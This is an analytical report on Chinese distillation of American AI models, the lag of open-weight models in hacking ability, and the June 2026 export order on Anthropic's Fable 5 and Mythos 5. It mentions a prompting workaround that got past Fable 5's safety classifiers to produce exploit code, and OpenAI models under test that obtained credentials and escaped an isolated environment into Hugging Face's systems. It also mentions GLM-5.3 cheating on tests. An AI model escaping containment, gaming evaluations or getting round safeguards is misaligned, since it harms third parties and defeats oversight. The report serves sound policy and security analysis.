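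| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Main skills sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding censored topics |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Using software tools, programming, interpreting images |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Programming, using software tools |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Software engineering, planning and carrying out long tasks |

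The skills in the last row come from The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

Alibaba's alleged exchanges averaged about 26 per account per day across 25,000 accounts and 44 days. A programmer who uses Claude at work could easily send more. The traffic probably wasn't spread evenly, but a company that looked only for unusually busy accounts could miss most of it.

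Single prompts look harmless. In one example that Anthropic describes as typical, the user tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Such a prompt becomes suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Resellers hide the coordination. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' prompts with requests from unrelated customers.

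Anthropic caught MiniMax while MiniMax was still collecting answers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names the four companies in the table along with StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies allege that these companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of their strategy. They also allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, then one of Anthropic's most advanced models.

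Some details in the agencies' advisory are doubtful, which is a good reason not to treat every item in it as established. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But Anthropic didn't release Claude Sonnet 4.5 until September 2025, eight months after DeepSeek had published the first versions of both models. The agencies also list gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI had published its weights for anyone to use. The main accusation doesn't depend on these details, and it agrees with what the AI companies had disclosed separately. For example, Just Security reports that OpenAI told a House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

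### Denials and commercial interests

The White House had made a similar accusation in April, in a memo by its science adviser, Michael Kratsios. The Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. When American officials threatened sanctions after Kimi K3's release in July, China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the officials had no evidence and were applying a double standard. The ministry added that many American companies have distilled Chinese models, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

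Chinese officials were less dismissive in private. According to an American official cited by AsiaOne, they defended distillation as a standard technique at a meeting in Chengdu in July. They said they were open to acting against cases that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no commitments.

Alibaba didn't immediately respond to questions about Anthropic's letter. DeepSeek has denied part of the charge. It told reviewers of its 2025 *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but accepted that its web training text would have contained some AI-written material.

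The ministry also argued that Chinese models had come out too soon after the American ones for distillation to explain them. That argument is weak if MiniMax could switch to a new teacher in a day. The complaint about double standards is stronger. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. Still, using a model that its owner has published is different from querying a closed one through thousands of false accounts.

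Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter because distillers use its product to build cheaper competitors, and it was asking the government for help shortly before it offered shares to the public. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asks how well Anthropic could defend its lead. Anthropic also supports controls on chip exports, and it can point to distillation when people cite good Chinese models as proof that those controls have failed. It says it identified the companies from account records, network addresses and, in some cases, confirmation by other firms. Outsiders can't check most of this. But Anthropic also had a reason to keep quiet, because admitting that rivals can cheaply copy part of its product is unlikely to help it sell shares.

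### How much distillation explains

Proof that a company collected millions of answers doesn't show how much those answers improved its models. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, describing distillation as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The documents Reuters reviewed show that the practice has become common in Chinese industry, but not how much of the progress it explains.

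Controlled experiments are more informative because researchers can train the same student with and without a teacher. DeepSeek did this for its R1 paper in January 2025, with R1 as the teacher. Its engineers fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. This student scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students. The same starting model scored 47.0% after a long course of reinforcement learning without a teacher. At least in this contest, the student came close to R1, which scored 79.8% and is about twenty times its size.

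Other experiments measure how much the teacher's full reasoning helps a student. Anthropic trained some students on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and others on only summaries of it. On a test of repairing real software, the first group scored 80.4% and the second 71.8%, according to Xu (许) in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. OpenAI also found that exact reasoning gave students an advantage, which persisted after a little reinforcement learning, according to O’Shei (2026) in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*.

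In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue that real distillers don't stop after fine-tuning. They found that after reinforcement learning, students trained on data anyone can easily get from commercial services improved as much as those trained on the full hidden reasoning. OpenAI's students may have kept their advantage because they had less reinforcement learning. If so, access to the hidden reasoning mostly saves a student further training.

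These results make the American official's view plausible for particular skills, such as programming, but they don't cover everything a developer has to do. Each experiment began with a competent student, and someone had to design that model and train it on trillions of tokens. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the large American developers, notes that a student's ability depends partly on the computing power available to train it. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) treats distillation as a national security threat, but also says China has the talent, energy and data to rival American developers. Distillation has probably saved Chinese companies a lot of time and money, but nobody has shown that it contributed more than their own work.

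Distillation does change what low cost figures mean. The three agencies call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data from American models. DeepSeek's fees for that data may have been small. Even at a dollar each, the 150,000 exchanges Anthropic counted would have cost only $150,000. The larger omission is the billions that American companies spent building the teacher models.

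The same applies to Zhipu, whose model came close to Anthropic's at finding security flaws soon after the June order. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that Zhipu distilled the hacking and security skills of leading American models. If so, Zhipu's success is poor evidence of what a company could do without American models to distill.

### Whether a student can pass its teacher

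A distiller can help a student become better than its teacher by selecting which of the teacher's answers it imitates. Imitating all of them perfectly would reproduce the teacher's mistakes. Suppose a teacher solves a certain kind of problem 60% of the time, and its attempts are independent. If the distiller asks five times, the chance of at least one correct solution is 1 − 0.4^5, or about 99%. A student trained only on the correct solutions learns from much better answers than the teacher usually gives. The distiller can also combine the strengths of several teachers, and reinforcement learning can make the student better than all of them.

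Distillation works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check answers. Selecting good answers about business strategy, for example, is much harder, so a student model may well learn its teacher's errors.

Overtaking the company behind the teacher is harder than overtaking one of its models, because a distiller can question only models that are already on sale while their developer is working on the next. In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, Dario Amodei argued that distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier but can't make them equal or superior. The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 similarly warned that relying too heavily on the technique could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Kratsios went further and argued that the abilities of distilled models may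 not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Better defences could slow a distiller's next model but wouldn't affect the models it already has.

Even a student that never overtakes its teacher can still acquire a particular dangerous skill, a few months late.

### Defences and what they cost honest users

Companies first try to keep distillers from opening accounts. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types fraudsters used most. It also shares warning signs with other AI companies and cloud providers. The three agencies advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can. But when a company closes an account, a reseller can open another.

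Companies therefore also try to make the answers less useful for training, mainly by hiding the model's reasoning or showing customers only a summary of it. Distillers respond by trying to get the model to repeat its reasoning in another form. In October 2026 Anthropic described new measures against this. Xu reports that newly created developer accounts can no longer edit the record of a conversation with Claude, that filters block attempts to extract its reasoning, and that accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic's own figure that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times less reasoning than before. OpenAI has made similar changes. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract earlier reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the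 time with the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

Cutting harvested data by 90% to 99% may reduce what students learn by a much smaller proportion. A 99% cut to 28.8 million exchanges would still leave 288,000, and the Shanghai team used only about 5,000 answers. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that a defence is probably ineffective if someone can roughly reconstruct the reasoning from what it reveals. They suggest that defences that examine requests in batches could work better.

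A company can also make its answers less useful for training other models. *Antidistillation Sampling* describes a method that slightly changes the teacher's choice of words so that a student learns less from them. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) rewrite the teacher's reasoning for the same purpose in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*. They also use the rewriting to embed a watermark, a hidden pattern that can later reveal whether a student trained on the reasoning. The American agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, but a customer wrongly suspected would then be paying for worse answers without knowing it.

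Hiding a model's reasoning causes problems for all its users. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need to see it, because it often gives the first sign that an AI system working on its own is going wrong. Anthropic's filters wrongly block fewer than one request in a thousand, but that could still mean hundreds of errors per million honest requests. Anthropic has charged for blocked requests since 24 September, and the new restrictions have forced some developers to update their software.

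Anthropic also gives up revenue by blocking distillers, since they are paying customers. It has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic, and acknowledges that doing nothing would be easier. Its efforts will achieve little if distillers can get equally good answers from a less careful competitor. Osmonbekov notes that American export controls don't currently cover unauthorised distillation, so AI companies must rely mainly on their own terms of use and technical defences.

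None of these defences works for a teacher with open weights. Its users need no account, can read all its reasoning and probabilities, and can ask as many questions as their computers can handle. The usefulness of a closed model's defences therefore depends partly on how good the best open-weight teacher is.

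## How far freely available models trail the best closed ones

Open-weight models tend to match the best closed models within about two to seven months. Based on the estimates of algorithmic progress above, a group with $1 million would have to wait between one and seven years before it could train a model as good as one that cost $500 million. But it can download an equivalent model as soon as a richer developer publishes one.

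### How to measure a lag

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model reaching it. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes it as a subtraction. If an open-weight model comes out on date D with a score of S, then:

lag = D − T

Here T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored S or more.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives its score as 337 on an index designed for comparing models over time. Claude Fable 5.1, the first public closed model to score that high, came out 64 days earlier. No better open-weight model appeared in the next 29 days, so by 3 December the best one was 93 days behind.

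Some of K3.1 Pro's abilities took longer than 64 days to reach open-weight models, because it was also the first open-weight model to reach the levels just below its own score, which closed models had passed earlier. The lag at release is therefore the shortest wait for any ability the release makes newly available.

After the best closed model improves suddenly, an open-weight model can be only a few months behind and still be much less capable, failing at tasks the leading model does routinely. In June 2026, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index that yaroslavvb used, which put it 3.4 months behind, but the best closed model had already reached 60.

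The strongest open-weight models also need specialised servers, so people with only a good graphics card wait longer for a model they can run to match the frontier. As of August 2025, models small enough for consumer hardware did so within a year, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

### Tests of hacking ability

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the lag for one dangerous ability, breaking into computers. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro in two ways.

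They first set 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. Eighteen were within reach of a technical person with little security experience, while eight required ten years of experience or more. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

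The other test, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model had ten runs. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model at hacking even when it was new. AISI gives this test less weight because it has only a few such networks. A model may also stall because it lacks persistence on long tasks rather than hacking skill.

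AISI estimates an overall lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The true lag may be slightly shorter, since the researchers did not tune their set-up to get the best results from the open models. But the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched were released in February 2026 or earlier. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its result should not be used to predict how soon open-weight models would follow.

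An early indication came from Kimi K3, which AISI tested with its US government counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shortly before Moonshot published the weights. They used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model has to build an exploit, a program that uses a flaw to attack a computer, and earns partial credit for progress.

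| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| Tasks with full code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten runs | 1 | – | 6 and 7 for the two best |

Full code execution, the most serious result an exploit can have, means that the attacker can run any program on the target. The Decoder reports that GLM-5.2 also never achieved it; the other figures are from UK AISI / CAISI (2026).

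With only ten runs, one success is consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from under 1% to about 44%. Even a 10% rate could be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, since seven independent attempts would give a better than even chance of at least one success. In a real network, though, failed attempts might alert the defenders, and The Last Ones has no defenders.

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from the assessment that the gap is real but narrowing. K3's results are good evidence that the gap existed in July. The evidence that it is narrowing comes mainly from AISI's comparison with 2025.

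The gap in building complete exploits closed considerably the next month, when Zhipu released GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested it for Anthropic and found that it could build such exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, reports their figures. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. On a second test of 100 tasks they scored 4% and 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 scored zero. (Testers run ExploitBench in different ways, so these counts should not be compared with those in the table.)

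Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April, so open-weight models took a little over four months to reach this ability. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see its rivals, but Epoch AI's separate measurement gives a similar result. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, seem to count those months back from October, which would mean GLM-5.3 matches the closed models of March or April, about when Mythos Preview appeared. If so, GLM-5.3 was only four or five months behind when it came out in August.

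### The lag in other subjects

Measured lags in general ability are similar, though they vary with the tests used. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used other organisations' data to put the lag at four to eight months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports results for hacking and overall ability separately.

| Measured by | Subject | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Average | 3 months |
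| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average since January | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly, from photographs | Best available | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
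| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 by December |

The evidence here does not clearly show that the general lag has shrunk since late 2025. Epoch AI found that freely available models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points on its index in the first months of 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

It is also unclear whether hacking ability spreads faster or slower than other abilities. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability, but in Epoch AI's figures, open-weight models later in the year appear to be further from the frontier in hacking than in general ability. AISI cautions against applying its result to other subjects, so the result is not a basis for estimating how soon an open-weight model could help someone make a biological weapon.

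### What makes a lag look shorter or longer

Developers can make the lag look shorter by tuning their models for well-known tests, and the training data may also include the test questions. Zhipu placed GLM-5.2's programming ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI checked this with PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, and found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. On a public mathematics test, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Opus 4.8 scored 97.1%, but every leading model gets nearly full marks on that test, so it can't measure the lag.

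*My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores. One cause could be distillation, which copies skills unevenly. The Decoder suggests this may explain Kimi K3's weakness at exploits, but nobody has shown that it does. Models can also raise their scores by cheating. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes GLM-5.3 doing so in tests by the security company Irregular.

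Unreleased models have the opposite effect, because open-weight models are further behind the best models inside AI companies than the published lags suggest. Raschka counts only models that the public can use, which excludes Mythos Preview, and he notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. But the longer lead doesn't help defenders who can't use the unreleased models.

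CAISI and AISI also switched off the external safeguards on the closed American models before testing them for hacking ability. That is the right way to find out what a model can do, but the public versions may refuse or block the same requests. A criminal with an ordinary account may therefore gain more from a weaker open-weight model than from a stronger closed one.

### Sixteen days after the June order

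The June 2026 order covered Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Sixteen days later, Zhipu nearly matched them at finding bugs, and guillermopower concludes from this that the capability "walked out the door in just over two weeks". If that were right, the lag in bug-finding would be too short to matter.

But Zhipu must have nearly finished its model when the order came on 12 June. It released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, according to *Alert* (Sivesind, 2026), or on 16 June, according to CAISI. During the rest of the sixteen days, people tried the model and newspapers wrote about it. *New Chinese Open-Weight AI Model On Par With Mythos* (Asokan, 2026) traces the comparison with Mythos to a Wall Street Journal report of 26 June.

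The evidence for near-equality was also thin. The Miami Herald noted that Zhipu's claim rested on a viral post, with no benchmark paper, and that outsiders could not test Mythos. CAISI did have access to Mythos Preview, and it found a wide gap:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive, a set of 285 hacking puzzles | 39.3% | 65.6% |

CAISI and AISI both judged GLM-5.2 to be similar to Opus 4.6, which came out in February. Aspen Digital reports that XBOW, a company that uses AI to test networks for weaknesses, thought GLM-5.2 would have been the next Mythos if it had come out six months earlier.

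The claim holds up better when limited to finding flaws. Sivesind cites a test by the security company Semgrep in which GLM-5.2 performed in roughly the same range as Claude at detecting vulnerabilities. Detecting a flaw is usually easier than building an exploit for it. Aspen Digital also reports that the security researcher Niels Provos reproduced some of Mythos's findings with older Claude models and a good harness, the software that connects a model to tools and memory. So the ability to find flaws was probably available to people outside Anthropic's partners before the order, regardless of what Zhipu did.

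Zhipu made a similar claim for GLM-5.3 in August. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), the company reported that the model beat Fable 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in real software, although it did worse on other security tests. The CyberGym result alone would have suggested that the lag was gone, but two months later Epoch AI put it at six to seven months.

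Raschka's figures give a fairer estimate of how long the order could have kept Fable 5's general abilities out of reach. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken it on his index by 4 November. Another open-weight model may have done so sooner. A lasting and fully effective restriction might therefore have kept those abilities out of reach for up to five months. The actual order could not have done so, because the Commerce Department lifted it on 30 June.

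Aspen Digital makes a better case against such orders. It argues that restrictions lose their effect as open-weight models catch up, and that the government should be helping defenders use the best models. A five-month lead does little to help defenders who can't use the leading model, and many couldn't in June.

### What defenders can do with a few months

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, much like Pilz and colleagues' critical period. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners so they could use this time. Fasano and colleagues report that the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

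Fixing them has been much slower. Aspen Digital follows the figures for more than 1,000 open-source projects that Anthropic scanned with the model:

| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected vulnerabilities | 23,019 |
| Confirmed as real and of high or critical severity | 1,587 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | about 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

This was about six weeks after Anthropic announced the model. If maintainers had kept the same pace, they would have fixed roughly 220 flaws by the time GLM-5.3 appeared in mid-August, fewer than half of those already reported in May. They may well have sped up, but several had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up. Finding more flaws during the lag does little good if maintainers don't have time to fix them.

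Organisations also have to install the repairs. For flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA knows attackers are using, the median time to a complete fix has risen from 32 to 43 days. Four months is enough time to install a repair, provided the organisation learns of the flaw early.

A published fix can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws in Firefox after the developers had published the fixes but before users received them. Software makers could use the time before freely available models catch up with the best closed ones to shorten that delay, which would protect users even from flaws that nobody has found yet.

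Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes how a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, which people called Black October, visibly strained defenders. He thinks the hurried repairs look like the system working as it should, and he expects the number of known vulnerabilities to keep rising for a long time. If he is right, a few months' warning will help defenders but won't give them enough time to finish the repairs.

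The lag could grow. Interconnects predicted in May that Chinese developers of open-weight models would run short of funding, perhaps before the end of 2026, and that their progress would suffer three to nine months later. If they stopped publishing, other developers might take much longer to release models as good as the closed ones. A longer lag would delay only abilities that open-weight models still lack. People who downloaded GLM-5.3 in August, for example, would still have a model that can build exploits.

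## Controls while the weights are held privately

Nobody can take GLM-5.3 back from the people who downloaded it, but a company or government can still decide who uses a model whose weights are closed. To enforce that decision, it needs a point of control, meaning a person, company, file or facility through which access must pass. The stored file is one, because an outsider would have to steal it to get the weights. The others are the service customers use to access the model and the developer's decision to publish the weights.

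### Guarding the file

The developer and any cloud company that runs the model have to guard the weights file. They have a chance of succeeding because customers can use the model without a copy of the file. Secret ciphers were much harder to protect. RC4 was one of the ciphers that American firms could export with 40-bit keys, and its owner, RSA Data Security, had kept the design secret since 1987. But every program that used RC4 contained the cipher, so anyone with a copy of the program could try to work out the design. In 1994 somebody anonymously posted matching source code to a mailing list, and programmers everywhere could use the cipher from then on.

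To serve millions of people, an AI developer must load copies of its weights into the memory of many servers, and it has to guard them all. Anthropic, for example, also offers its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But the developer knows who owns each server and can agree on security rules with the owners.

The size of the file also helps. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes take about three and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit connection. Suppose the developer limits everything leaving the guarded machines to 10 megabits a second. Sending the file then takes:

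1.56 × 10^12 bytes × 8 ÷ 10^7 bits per second ≈ 1.25 million seconds

If outbound traffic is limited to 10 megabits a second, copying the weights out would take about two weeks, which gives the developer time to notice. The limit need not interfere much with the service, because text takes up only about four bytes per token, so 10 megabits a second is enough for some 300,000 tokens a second. Anthropic described limits of this kind in May 2025, when it tightened its security. Such limits would not protect a 128-bit encryption key, which a thief could send in an instant.

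In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, the report whose advice Muffett considered pointless. They listed 38 ways to attack a developer's weights, from bribing employees to exploiting unknown software flaws. They also defined five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker that a developer at that level could probably keep out.

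| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency, ordinary operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Leading state agency, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

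A level 3 attack costs at most about $1 million, roughly a five-hundredth of the estimated cost of Grok 4's final training run. If a gang with that budget can steal the weights, the expense of reproducing a model does little to protect it.

Attacks may also have become cheaper since 2024. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a state-sponsored group used Claude for an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work of spying on about thirty organisations. A few of the intrusions succeeded. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated that one AI-run attempt on a simulated company network cost about £65, although no public model had completed the attack. An operation that took ten professionals when RAND defined its levels may now take fewer people.

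Developers say little about how well they would withstand such attacks. When Anthropic tightened its security in 2025, it did not aim to stop a state that specifically targeted it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on consultations with more than 20 experts from industry, government and research. It concludes that AI companies face state threats that no company can deal with alone, and that the field has yet to adopt systematic security practices. Several of the contributors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies and could profit from the recommendations. RAND asked independent reviewers to check the paper for bias.

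An accident in July 2026 partly supports their concern. OpenAI was testing several of its most capable models, with reduced safeguards, in an environment it believed was isolated. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a separate company. No weights are known to have got out. But if a model under test can escape a sealed environment, an intruder might be able to send weights out the same way.

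### Hardware that holds the weights

Two of the experts' top ten priorities are protective hardware. Confidential computing, in fourth place, keeps weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip that uses them, so an administrator who controls the rest of the machine sees only scrambled data. A secure weight module, in eighth place, is a tamper-resistant device built to hold weights. It could take in a prompt and return an answer but would have no command for reading out the weights. Banks already protect their encryption keys with much smaller devices that work this way.

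Both would be harder to use during training, when the computer constantly changes the weights and engineers need to inspect them. A module also protects only the copies inside it, so one forgotten backup could make it useless.

The NSA tried something similar in 1993 with its Clipper chip, which contained a classified cipher, Skipjack, in tamper-resistant hardware. The design remained secret until the agency declassified it in 1998. Hardly anyone wanted the chip, because the government would hold a copy of each chip's key and other strong ciphers were freely available. Weights in a secure module would likewise lose their value once a comparable model was free to download.

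### Theft by a state and a public leak

The experts ranked a national policy to deter states from theft and sabotage above every technical measure. Deterrence makes sense if determined states will sometimes break in no matter what a company does.

According to Just Security, whoever has a model's weights can run the model without restrictions, modify it for malicious purposes and study it to develop a competitor. But theft by a state adds only one holder. The state has reason to keep the weights to itself, since publishing them would give away its advantage and probably reveal the theft. It would also have to steal again to get the next model. If its own developers are only a few months behind, the theft mostly saves it those months.

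A public leak gives the same file to anyone who wants it, including criminals who could never have stolen it themselves. Security at level 3 is worth having even if a foreign intelligence agency could defeat it, because it keeps out the people most likely to sell or post what they steal. However, a state might still publish a stolen model to damage an American company's business, or lose it to another thief.

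### The June 2026 order

A developer can cut off access to a hosted model much more easily than it can guard the weights, because customers can use the model only through the developer's servers. The US government made use of this in June 2026.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 was for general use and had classifiers (smaller AI systems that block requests for dangerous help with hacking), while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past the classifiers. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive passed the findings on to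 the government, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026).

The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the finding was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that the workaround opened up the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Anthropic says the workaround exposed none of them, and that the government offered only spoken evidence of a narrow bypass. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, summarises the government's version as told by its former AI adviser David Sacks, who says officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and acted only after it refused.

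Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The licence requirement covered foreigners abroad, in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. The department gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

The order also covered foreigners living in America, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in the time it had, so it shut out everyone, including the Americans whose access the government had not restricted. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says Anthropic had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people.

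The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June the Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees, and restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that he withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the risk that they would fall into the wrong hands. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests.

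One letter had cut off users all over the world in an evening, and they could do nothing about it because none of them had the weights. The encryption controls never gave the government such power. The State Department could refuse a licence for the next sale of a program, but a copy of PGP in Helsinki kept working without any contact with its author.

A more selective order would be easier to evade. If Anthropic had continued to serve Americans and checked their documents, foreigners could have borrowed an American's account or used the resellers that distillers use. Even a complete shutdown affects only one company's models. Anthropic found that every other model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic was defending its product, but other researchers can repeat such a test. If the result is right,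 the order didn't deprive attackers of the ability that prompted it.

### What the shutdown cost

Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. Defenders also lost a tool. EFF, which fought the encryption controls in the 1990s, calls the order arbitrary because other models with similar hacking abilities faced no export controls.

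The ban on foreign employees was odd for a safety measure. Up to 70% of technical staff at leading American AI companies are foreign-born, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). Some of them are citizens or permanent residents, whom the order didn't cover, but Rozenshtein warns that this kind of control could shut out the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

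Competitors quickly took advantage of the order. Zhipu promoted GLM-5.2 as a model that any business could download and run across borders, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised frontier ability without the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat these launches as responses to the order, but probably only the advertising was a response to it.

The argument about trust is more convincing. A foreign hospital or ministry that has seen a model become unavailable overnight has good reason to prefer one it can download. If Washington often used its power to cut off access, it would push customers towards models it can't switch off.

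### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The legal basis for the order was uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the letter as an "is informed" notice. The Commerce Department can use these notices to tell a single company, confidentially, that it needs a licence for a particular export, and had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order applied to foreigners from all countries.

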